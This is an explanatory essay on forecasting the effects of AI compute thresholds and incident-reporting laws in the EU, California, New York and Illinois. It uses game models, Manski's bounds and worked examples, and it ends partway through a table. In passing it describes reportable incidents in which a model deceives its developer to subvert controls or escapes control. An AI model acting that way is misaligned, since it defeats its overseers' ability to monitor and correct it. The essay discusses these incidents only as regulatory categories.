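# Predicting the effects of AI compute thresholds and incident-reporting rules when behaviour is disputed

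## The rules and the behaviour they depend on

Several governments now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models according to how much computation went into training them. A developer whose model passes a set amount, the compute threshold, must document how it handles the gravest risks of its models and tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. The European Union included such a rule in its AI Act of 2024. California followed in 2025, and laws in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Binding rules of this kind remain rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

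These laws set few standards for how safe a model has to be. Their effects depend mostly on the choices developers and officials make about how large a model to train, how hard to look for problems, what to count as an incident, and whom to investigate. Little is known about those choices, and informed people disagree about them.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which measures speed.

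An analyst can estimate the total in two ways. The first, a common rule of thumb for language models, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training, and then by six. For example, an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13), or about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. If 20,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 150 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. Both invented examples are just above the threshold in the American state laws, and a small error in any input could put them below it.

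Lawmakers want a trigger that separates the few models at the frontier from the many behind it, ideally before anyone knows what a new model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for using compute. Outsiders may be able to detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the total number of operations is a rough proxy for capability. Under California's law, a state department that advises on updating the definition must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the determination is simple, and whether people outside the company can verify it. Developers can work out early and fairly easily whether they will cross a compute threshold, since they plan their chips and running time in advance. Outside verification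 is much weaker. Ansari finds that the European, American and British arrangements all rely on the figures developers report, with no independent technical check.

There is a separate dispute about whether compute is a good proxy for risk. A fixed threshold rests on the assumptions that compute separates riskier models from safer ones and that it will continue to do so. Ansari calls both assumptions problematic and points out that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to less than two years of growth.

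### Four laws

The European rule applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The AI Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. A provider may still argue under Article 52 that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model under Article 51 even if it is below the threshold.

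The three state laws share a template, and Dunne (2026) says they appear to be intentionally coordinated. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) recur almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three define a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

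All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report incidents. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. "Catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

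New York's fines and the dates for the state laws come from legal and trade summaries. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* dates the governor's signing of the final version to 27 March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the Illinois signing to 6 July 2026. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the New York penalties, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* confirms that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Articles 3, 55, 101 and 113 of the EU AI Act (2024 text) define a serious incident and set the reporting duty, the fines and the dates.

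| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the fuller duties | $500 million, for the fuller duties | $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | As California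 | As California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
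| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

European rules require incident reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance, sets initial deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

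The definitions differ more than the thresholds do. One death is enough for a serious incident in Europe, but in the states a death counts only if it happens in one of the listed ways. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is not reportable there if nobody is hurt. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the European rules by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, and no way to escalate a harm on the grounds that it would be irreversible. The states' closest equivalent to a near-miss rule is the clause on deceptive models, which requires no injury.

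The deadlines also start at different moments. California's fifteen days run from "discovering" the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York uses both that test and the developer's own determination. A company that investigates slowly gains more time under California's wording than under the other two states' wording.

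Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers. A company with revenue below $500 million that uses investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under these clauses if it does not. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that qualifies it as large.

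The rules were still changing in late 2026. New York opened its registration portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), the governor is considering whether to require emergency shutdown mechanisms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government's active opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

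### From rule to result

For any of these laws to prevent harm, several things have to happen in turn, and each depends on how somebody behaves.

The rule must first cover the developers whose models matter. A forecast that counts the models above the threshold assumes that developers train what they would have trained anyway and count their operations honestly. Ansari doubts that anyone could tell whether they do. A developer might spread a training run across reporting boundaries, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and ends up more capable than its own operation count suggests. Even if every developer is honest, the threshold can exclude developers of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train such models and fall below 10^26 operations on published estimates. California's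 lawmakers knowingly accepted this kind of exclusion. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records late amendments that left out models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a developer. Lawmakers acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

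For the rules to have an effect, covered developers must also change what they do. The state laws assume that transparency will make developers act more safely. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft of SB 53 as a light-touch approach that relied on transparency to ensure safety and prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. The final law does, however, bind a company to the framework it publishes. This might turn good intentions into practice, but it might equally reward vague drafting, because a company cannot easily breach a promise that commits it to little. A company may also revise its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

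Researchers disagree about the same question in Europe. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's view that compliance with AI rules is divisible because a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which costs little compared with building the model. Iradukunda answers that the safety measures in the European Code of Practice operate on the model itself, so separate versions for separate markets would cost too much and signatories will apply the Code worldwide. A new European duty would mainly produce more European documents if Christoph is right, but would also change the models that Californians use if Iradukunda is right. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if the rules come to require changes to the model.

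A developer can report only the incidents it notices. The state frameworks must describe how the company identifies incidents, but the laws leave the method and the effort to the company. Noticing can be difficult under the clause on deceptive models, because the developer that must report the deception is also the one the model has deceived. After noticing an event, the developer has to decide that it meets the definition and then send the report, knowing that the report may draw an investigation. The California Legislature found timely reporting "essential", and its law gives some reason to expect companies to comply, because members of the public can file reports and employees who work on the risk of such incidents are protected if they disclose violations. The Illinois audits will be of limited help with incident reporting, because the auditor checks compliance with the section of the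 act on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section.

It is also uncertain what officials will do with a report. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to produce evidence about risk and on government bodies to verify it. Verification needs staff, expertise and political backing. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and still has to decide how to triage information about incidents. Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, is more pessimistic about Europe and considers enforcement against frontier developers there politically fragile. Officials' legal powers under SB 53 are also limited. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of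 government, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and SB 53 gives neither the power to order a model off the market.

Incident reporting reduces harm only if somebody acts on the reports in time and the law covers the model that poses the danger. California's findings state that incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's version of the sentence mentions monitoring but not responding. Both legislatures add that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, so much of the expected benefit depends on how the companies behave.

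### Three things to predict, and the comparison behind each

People who ask whether these laws will "work" may be asking about their effect on coverage, information or harm. Coverage is the number of developers or models under the duties. Information is what the regulator learns about incidents and risks. Harm is the deaths, injuries and damage that AI models cause. A law can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a lower threshold could double coverage without producing any useful reports, and a large increase in reports could fail to reduce harm.

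A prediction about the effect of a law on any of the three compares Y(1), the outcome in a given place and period with the law in force, with Y(0), the outcome in the same place and period without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes happens, and no one can observe the other, called the counterfactual outcome, however good the records are. An analyst can substitute last year's figures or those of another state, but then has to assume that they resemble the missing outcome. For last year's figures, that assumption is doubtful because frontier compute is doubling every six months.

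Even a law's effect on coverage can't be measured from a list of covered developers alone. Illinois will publish the names of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, but this list gives only Y(1), the outcome with the law in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six models pass 10^26 operations in a year and two more stop at 9 × 10^25. If the developers of those two had no use for a larger model, the law has lost no coverage. If they stopped short to avoid the law, it would have covered eight models without their reaction, and it has also changed which models exist. The published list is the same in both cases. A legislature that wants to know how many models a different threshold would cover faces the same difficulty, since developers may plan around the new threshold as they did around the old one.

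To measure how much information a rule adds, we also need to know what the regulator would have learnt without it. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings, and two developers published accounts of incidents during testing in July 2026. Suppose, in another invented case, that California receives twelve incident reports in a year, and that the companies would have disclosed eight of the incidents without the law. The law has then added four reports and perhaps earlier notice of the other eight. We also can't tell from the twelve reports how complete the reporting is, that is, what share of reportable incidents reach the regulator. Completeness is 80 per cent if fifteen such incidents occurred, but 20 per cent if sixty did.

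Outsiders will see even less than the regulator does. Incident reports are exempt from public-records law in all three states. The states will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A federal rule could also reduce the information California receives. California may designate a federal standard as equivalent to its reporting duty, and a developer that follows that standard then satisfies SB 53 even if the standard doesn't require reports to California.

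Because the laws overlap, an estimate of one law's effect has to specify which of the others would remain in force without it. Of the three states, only California had its reporting duty in force during 2026. From January 2027 a developer active in all three will have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so California's fifteen-day deadline may add little to what American officials as a group already know. SB 53's effect in 2027 could therefore be close to zero if the comparison is repealing it while the other two laws stand, but large if the comparison is a country with no such laws.

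People care most about harm, but how much harm would have occurred without the law is the hardest counterfactual to estimate, because the events these laws mainly aim to prevent are rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2 per cent without a law and 1 per cent with it (these figures are also invented), the probability of five years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of whether the law had halved the risk or done nothing.

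## The case for one model or one set of probabilities

No one can observe the counterfactual outcome, so anyone predicting the effects of these laws must make assumptions about how developers and regulators behave. One approach is to write those assumptions down as a formal model, work out what the people in it would do under each rule, and report the answer.

A formal model gives a definite answer and shows how it was reached, so a critic can attack a particular assumption. Its prediction can also turn out to be false, unlike a forecast that almost anything might happen. Such models are still scarce for AI regulation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify the effects of the many proposals.

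### A game of users, developers and regulators

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model regulation as a game among populations of users, developers and regulators. In each encounter, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy more successful members of their own population instead of calculating their best strategy.

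Compliance costs the developer c_P and enforcement costs the regulator c_R. Punishing a violator it catches costs the regulator a further v and the violator u. A sale brings the developer b_P, and the regulator receives funding b_R only if users adopt AI. Users gain b_U from a safe system and ε × b_U from an unsafe one, where ε is negative if the unsafe system does more harm than good. If the user adopts, the payoffs are as follows.

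| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Complies | Does not enforce | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Does not comply | Enforces | ε × b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Does not comply | Does not enforce | ε × b_U | b_P | b_R |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but complying developers and enforcing regulators still bear their costs.

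Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. A developer gains uxz − c_P by complying, where u is the fine. A regulator gains −c_R − x(1 − y)v by enforcing, which is negative whatever everyone else does. Regulators therefore gradually stop enforcing, and once z reaches zero, a developer who complies simply loses c_P. A larger fine can't prevent this, because the fine is multiplied by z. Users end up adopting unsafe AI if it is still worth something to them, and avoiding AI if it is not.

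Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for catching violators. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement brings compliance, regulators stop enforcing because there are too few violators left to catch, and violations return. The second remedy relies on users who adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record, so a regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding. When all users behave this way and all developers comply, a regulator that enforces gains b_R − c_R, its benefit minus the cost of enforcement. In simulations with b_R set at 4, safe development and trust prevail when c_R is 0.5 but not when it is 5. They recommend building up governments' capacity to assess AI systems and helping users see which regulators are effective.

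All of this depends on the regulator being self-interested. If officials instead enforce because it is their job, z is always 1 and the developer's gain from complying is ux − c_P. With the values in the simulations (u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5), the developer gains from complying once more than a third of users adopt, and a larger fine lowers that share. Alalawi and colleagues defend the assumption of self-interest by pointing to governments that delegate enforcement to private audit firms. That describes Illinois's auditors better than it describes the attorneys general who bring penalty cases. The remedy of discerning users also fits the state laws poorly, since users will find it hard to judge a regulator from the anonymised totals that the states will publish.

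### Models that reach other conclusions

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models a similar game in which users and developers meet repeatedly, but the regulator is not a player. Punishment is built into the game, whereas in Alalawi and colleagues' model officials choose how much to enforce. In *Trust or Check?*, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, so a legislature that believed it would raise fines. If the legislature believed Alalawi and colleagues instead, it would first spend money on the regulator.

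Another model concerns where in the supply chain a rule should apply. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for one use. The developer first brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. They share revenue that grows with the final level, and each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own contribution:

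- developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The regulator can impose a minimum safety level on either firm or on both.

A safety rule can make products less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 2, the firms split revenue equally and both costs are 1. Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.5, final safety is 1.0 and each firm earns 0.75. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.9, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist has to reach 0.9 anyway. Final safety falls to 0.9. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, while the specialist's falls to 0.09, which is still enough to stay in business. If the law instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the specialist's product, final safety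 rises to 1.2 and each firm earns 0.84, more than without any rule.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that weak rules on specialist firms alone can backfire, and that suitable standards for both developers and specialists can benefit everyone. This result depends on firms obeying the rules. If the specialist in the illustration could ignore the 0.9 minimum without penalty, the developer could no longer count on it, and both firms would go back to contributing 0.5. Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough to make everyone comply, whereas compliance is uncertain in the game of Alalawi and colleagues. Even *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which designs rules to make obeying them in providers' interest, implicitly assumes that providers are rational.

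Neither model closely resembles these laws. The state laws apply to the developer and mainly require documents and reports, while Laufer and colleagues study a minimum level of safety. Neither game includes a developer's decision about whether to report an incident.

Whether a policy helps or harms sometimes depends on a few numbers in a single model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a race, and safety, which makes a disaster that hurts all of them less likely. With X_p and X_s as the compute used for each, performance is p = B·X_p^β and safety is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ). The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to the compute used for them, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the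 developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and developers double both kinds of spending. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster then change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). They fall by about 16 per cent if θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. A policy that reduces both kinds of spending by making compute more expensive therefore helps if θ is 1.5 but does harm if θ is 0.5. More generally, the effect depends on whether θ is above or below α/β. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off between safety and performance is more likely, but they cite much less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

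The models also disagree about competition. Jensen and colleagues find that when the trade-off is steep, bringing rivals closer together leads them to cut corners. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among the firms that use AI models generally raises investment in safety, because unsafe models cost those firms money and a provider can charge more for a safer one. In this second model, the competition is at a different point in the supply chain, and customers pay for safety as well as speed.

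*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) instead supports letting developers make binding pledges and punishing those who break them. In its race model, this works better than punishing all risk-taking, which can lead to over-regulation. SB 53 is fairly close to this policy because it holds companies to the frameworks they publish, although large developers must publish one.

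Supporters of formal models can reply that testing will sort the good ones from the bad. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports such a test, in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. Unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The preregistered prediction was that a higher maximum would make people play more safely, but players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. Their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

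Analyses that the researchers had not preregistered suggested that players were responding to their rival instead. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after the rival had done so, and when they were falling behind. If companies behave in the same way, raising a penalty that is already large may change little, though Unsafe play seems to have been more common at 10 per cent than at the higher levels. Fernández Domingos and Han then built a new model that reproduces the pattern, but they fitted it to results they already had, and it has not yet been tested on new data. People playing a short game are also a weak guide to how companies with boards and investors would behave.

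### Putting odds on the models

Someone who finds several of these models plausible can give each a probability instead of choosing one. The strongest argument for doing this is that a decision implies odds even if nobody states them. Suppose a legislature can spend its effort on either higher fines or a better-funded regulator. In this invented example, higher fines prevent ten incidents a year if officials reliably enforce the law and none if they don't. Funding the regulator prevents five a year if officials wouldn't otherwise have reliably enforced the law and none if they would. If p is the probability that officials reliably enforce the law without the extra funding, fines prevent 10p incidents a year on average and funding prevents 5(1 − p). A legislature that wants to prevent as many incidents as possible and chooses fines is acting as if p were more than one third. It might as well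 state its estimate of p, so that people can challenge it and revise it in light of new evidence.

The prediction for each policy is then the average of the models' predictions, weighted by each model's probability. If p is 0.6, fines are predicted to prevent six incidents on average, and funding two. A careful analyst also reports that fines will prevent either ten incidents or none, since the average alone doesn't show this.

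When there are too few records to estimate probabilities, analysts can ask experts for them, a method called expert elicitation. The organiser first turns a vague issue into precise questions. Each expert then gives a probability, or a low, middle and high value, without seeing the others' answers. In many versions, the experts next compare their reasons and revise their figures, and the organiser combines the results, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. There is some reason to trust people with such questions, since Manski (2011) reports in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask them to. However, he does not support relying on a single set of probabilities.

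For the AI laws, however, an organiser cannot score experts on how many incidents there would have been without SB 53, and the law's effect depends on that number. The organiser can score their forecasts of how many incident reports California will receive in 2027, because the state will eventually have the count. But an expert who forecasts that count well may know a lot about companies' reporting habits and little about what they would have done without the law.

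Supporters of averaging also point out that the average of several models often predicts better than the individual models. Climate scientists have found this when comparing models with past temperatures. Manski (2026) replies in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that this advantage may follow from algebra alone. Suppose two models predict 4 and 12 incident reports and the true number is 14. Their squared errors are 100 and 4, which average 52, while the mean prediction of 8 has a squared error of 36. The mean prediction's squared error can never exceed the models' average squared error, whatever the true number is, so this advantage is not evidence that the mean prediction is close to the truth. In this example, the model that predicted 12 was much closer than the mean.

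### Manski's objection

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since 1990 that policy analysts claim to know far more than they do. Conclusions, he says, depend on both data and assumptions. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but are harder to believe, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting a single figure that rests on assumptions few people have reason to accept.

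He distinguishes six forms of it. Conventional certitude is a prediction that is widely accepted but may be false. Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions, each stated with confidence, that start from different assumptions. Analysts conflate science with advocacy when they choose assumptions to support a conclusion they already held. Wishful extrapolation is applying a finding to new circumstances using indefensible assumptions. Illogical certitude rests on errors of reasoning, and media overreach is premature or exaggerated reporting.

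Manski's main example of conventional certitude is the American health-care law of 2010. In March that year, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, wrote that the legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. Its 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about that figure, and newspapers largely reported it as fact. For the following decade, the CBO offered only a "broad range" of savings, between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent of national output, and its director explained that changes in insurance coverage and medical practice were too hard to predict. Manski points out that those changes could begin soon after the law passed.

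Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, rejected the estimate and published his own, which was that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. The two figures were $700 billion apart and neither had a margin of error, so conventional certitude had turned into dueling certitudes. Holtz-Eakin had replaced the CBO's assumptions with others he preferred, without accusing it of faulty arithmetic, and each figure may follow correctly from its own assumptions.

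The cocaine studies of the 1990s are closer to the AI case, because one of them used a formal model of behaviour. Analysts at the RAND Corporation modelled how producers and users of cocaine respond to policy, and estimated the cost of cutting American consumption by one per cent. Their estimates were $34 million for treating users, $246 million for domestic enforcement, $366 million for intercepting shipments and $783 million for action in the producing countries. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) compared cocaine prices over time with operations against smugglers near the source. They concluded that such operations could achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions of dollars. The director of national drug policy cited RAND to support treatment, and the chairman of a congressional subcommittee cited IDA to support interception.

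A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and found neither a persuasive basis for policy. RAND's model relied on many unsupported assumptions about the market, and plausible changes to them could reverse its main conclusions. IDA had attributed every departure of prices from a smooth decline to operations against smugglers, ignoring anything else that might affect the market. The committee did value RAND's model as a coherent way to think about the problem. The games of developers and regulators deserve a similar verdict for now. They show why enforcement matters and how a rule can backfire, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to use them for forecasts in California or New York.

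An analyst who credited one of the AI laws with every change in incident reports after it took effect would be repeating IDA's mistake.

Practitioners argue that clients need a single figure rather than a range. When Manski presented his early work on ranges in 1988, the economist Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Officials have little time, and a wide range may let each side quote the end it likes. A subtler argument is that a legislature is a group with conflicting aims, and better information does not always lead such a group to a better decision. Manski accepts that this is true in theory, but says it gives no general reason to prefer single figures.

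British practice suggests that officials can work with ranges. Manski notes that the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as probabilities since 1996, and that British agencies proposing legislation must give upper and lower bounds for its costs and benefits alongside a central estimate. A legislature has to write one number into a statute, such as 10^26 operations, but it can choose that number without settling on one forecast of the statute's effects.

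The economist Milton Friedman offered a more principled defence of the single model in 1953. He argued that science aims at theories that correctly predict things not yet observed. When several theories fit the evidence equally well, the choice among them must be "to some extent arbitrary", though simplicity and fruitfulness can guide it. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why scientists must choose at all, when they could report what each surviving theory predicts. Manski also knows of no good reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true. Friedman's advice works best where predictions can soon be checked against new facts, which quickly reveal a wrong choice. With AI laws, a wrong assumption about what companies would have done without the law could go unnoticed for decades.

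Assigning probabilities to several models avoids the arbitrary choice of one, but Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that it often introduces the same false certainty. The analyst needs starting probabilities, and there is often little credible basis for any particular set. More data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. If two models predict the same records under the law and differ only about the counterfactual outcome, no number of those records will shift the odds between them. Dominitz and Manski add that the probabilities depend on which possibilities the analyst thought to include. Because probabilities must sum to one, giving any weight to a neglected model takes probability away from the others, even if nothing new has been learnt about them.

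A supporter of probabilities can answer that rough odds are better than none, and that an analyst with good reasons for thinking one model far-fetched should take them into account. This is persuasive when any reasonable odds would lead to the same decision. In the invented choice between fines and funding, a legislature that put the chance of reliable enforcement anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 would choose fines, so experts' disagreements within that range wouldn't matter. But a panel that settled on 0.4 would favour fines, while one that settled on 0.3 would favour funding the regulator. Because the state laws are so new, it is hard to see what evidence either panel could offer against the other.

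## The case for bounds built up in layers of assumptions

A legislature that can't choose between odds of 0.4 and 0.3 can ask its analysts for a range instead of a single figure. The analysts first work out the lowest and highest effects that fit the records, assuming nothing about how developers and regulators behave. Economists call such ranges bounds. The analysts then add assumptions one at a time and report how far each narrows the range. A reader who rejects an assumption can use the range reported before it was added.

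### What more data cannot settle

An analyst may be uncertain because there are too few records. If 5 of 50 models have an incident, the usual margin of error around the 10 per cent rate is about eight percentage points either way. If 500 of 5,000 do, it is less than one point. This sampling error shrinks as cases accumulate, but an identification problem remains however many cases there are. Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first drawing the distinction formally, in 1949. Koopmans imagined an analyst with unlimited data of a given kind and asked what that analyst would still be unable to work out.

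Household surveys have the same difficulty. Dominitz and Manski report that the Current Population Survey, the American government's main survey of employment, had a response rate of 67.1 per cent in July 2025, compared with nearly 90 per cent a decade earlier. If half of the households that respond say yes to a question, the share of all households that would say yes could be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent, depending on how the households that don't respond would have answered. A survey twice the size would have the same range, because twice as many households would not respond. In recent American election polls, fewer than 2 per cent of people respond, so the range for a yes-or-no question would span more than 98 percentage points.

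Only an assumption or a different kind of data can narrow these ranges. Official records might supply the incomes of people who refuse to state them. More often, analysts assume that the households that did not answer resemble those that did, which turns the range into a single figure of 50 per cent. Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, that single figure is less credible than the range.

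Manski's law of decreasing credibility provides no measure of credibility and no rule for when to stop adding assumptions. Manski treats credibility as a matter of degree and offers no deep definition of it. He advises analysts to start with assumptions that almost everyone accepts, so that people who disagree about much else can agree on the result, and only then to see what stronger assumptions add.

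### The range with no behavioural assumptions

In an invented example, an AI rule covers 60 per cent of the models in use. Over a year, 10 per cent of the covered models and 20 per cent of the uncovered ones have a serious incident. A legislator wants to know how the share of models with an incident would change if the rule covered all models instead of none.

The tempting answer is that it would fall by ten percentage points. But covered models may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with the rule. To allow for this, the analyst uses the law of total probability, by which the rate in a whole population is the average of the rates in its parts, weighted by their sizes. Two of the necessary rates are missing. Let u be the share of uncovered models that would have an incident under the rule, and v the share of covered models that would have one without it. Then:

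- rate with every model covered = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × u = 0.06 + 0.4u
- rate with no model covered = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × v = 0.08 + 0.6v
- effect of the rule = (0.06 + 0.4u) − (0.08 + 0.6v) = −0.02 + 0.4u − 0.6v

Nobody can observe u or v, but both are shares and so lie between 0 and 1. The effect is lowest when u is 0 and v is 1, which gives −0.62. It is highest when u is 1 and v is 0, which gives 0.38. The records are therefore consistent with a rule that prevents an incident for 62 per cent of models, a rule that causes one for 38 per cent, and any effect in between.

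The two ends are exactly 1 apart, as they would be for any yes-or-no outcome and any level of coverage, because each model has one counterfactual outcome that nobody sees. The uncovered 40 per cent of models add 0.4 to the width and the covered 60 per cent add 0.6, and the two shares always sum to 1. Without the records, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range, as Tabarrok (2008) points out in *Manski Bounds*.

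A range of width 1 that lies between −1 and 1 must include zero. More intuitively, any such records are consistent with a rule that changed nothing, because every model might have had the same outcome under the other regime. In the example, u would then be 0.20 and v would be 0.10, so the effect would be −0.02 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 0. Without an assumption, then, no one can tell from such records whether a rule reduces or increases incidents.

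### Adding assumptions one at a time

Each assumption in the table limits u, v or both, and the calculation puts the most extreme permitted values into the formula above.

| Assumption | Range of u | Range of v | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.02 + 0 − 0.60 = −0.62 | −0.02 + 0.40 − 0 = 0.38 |
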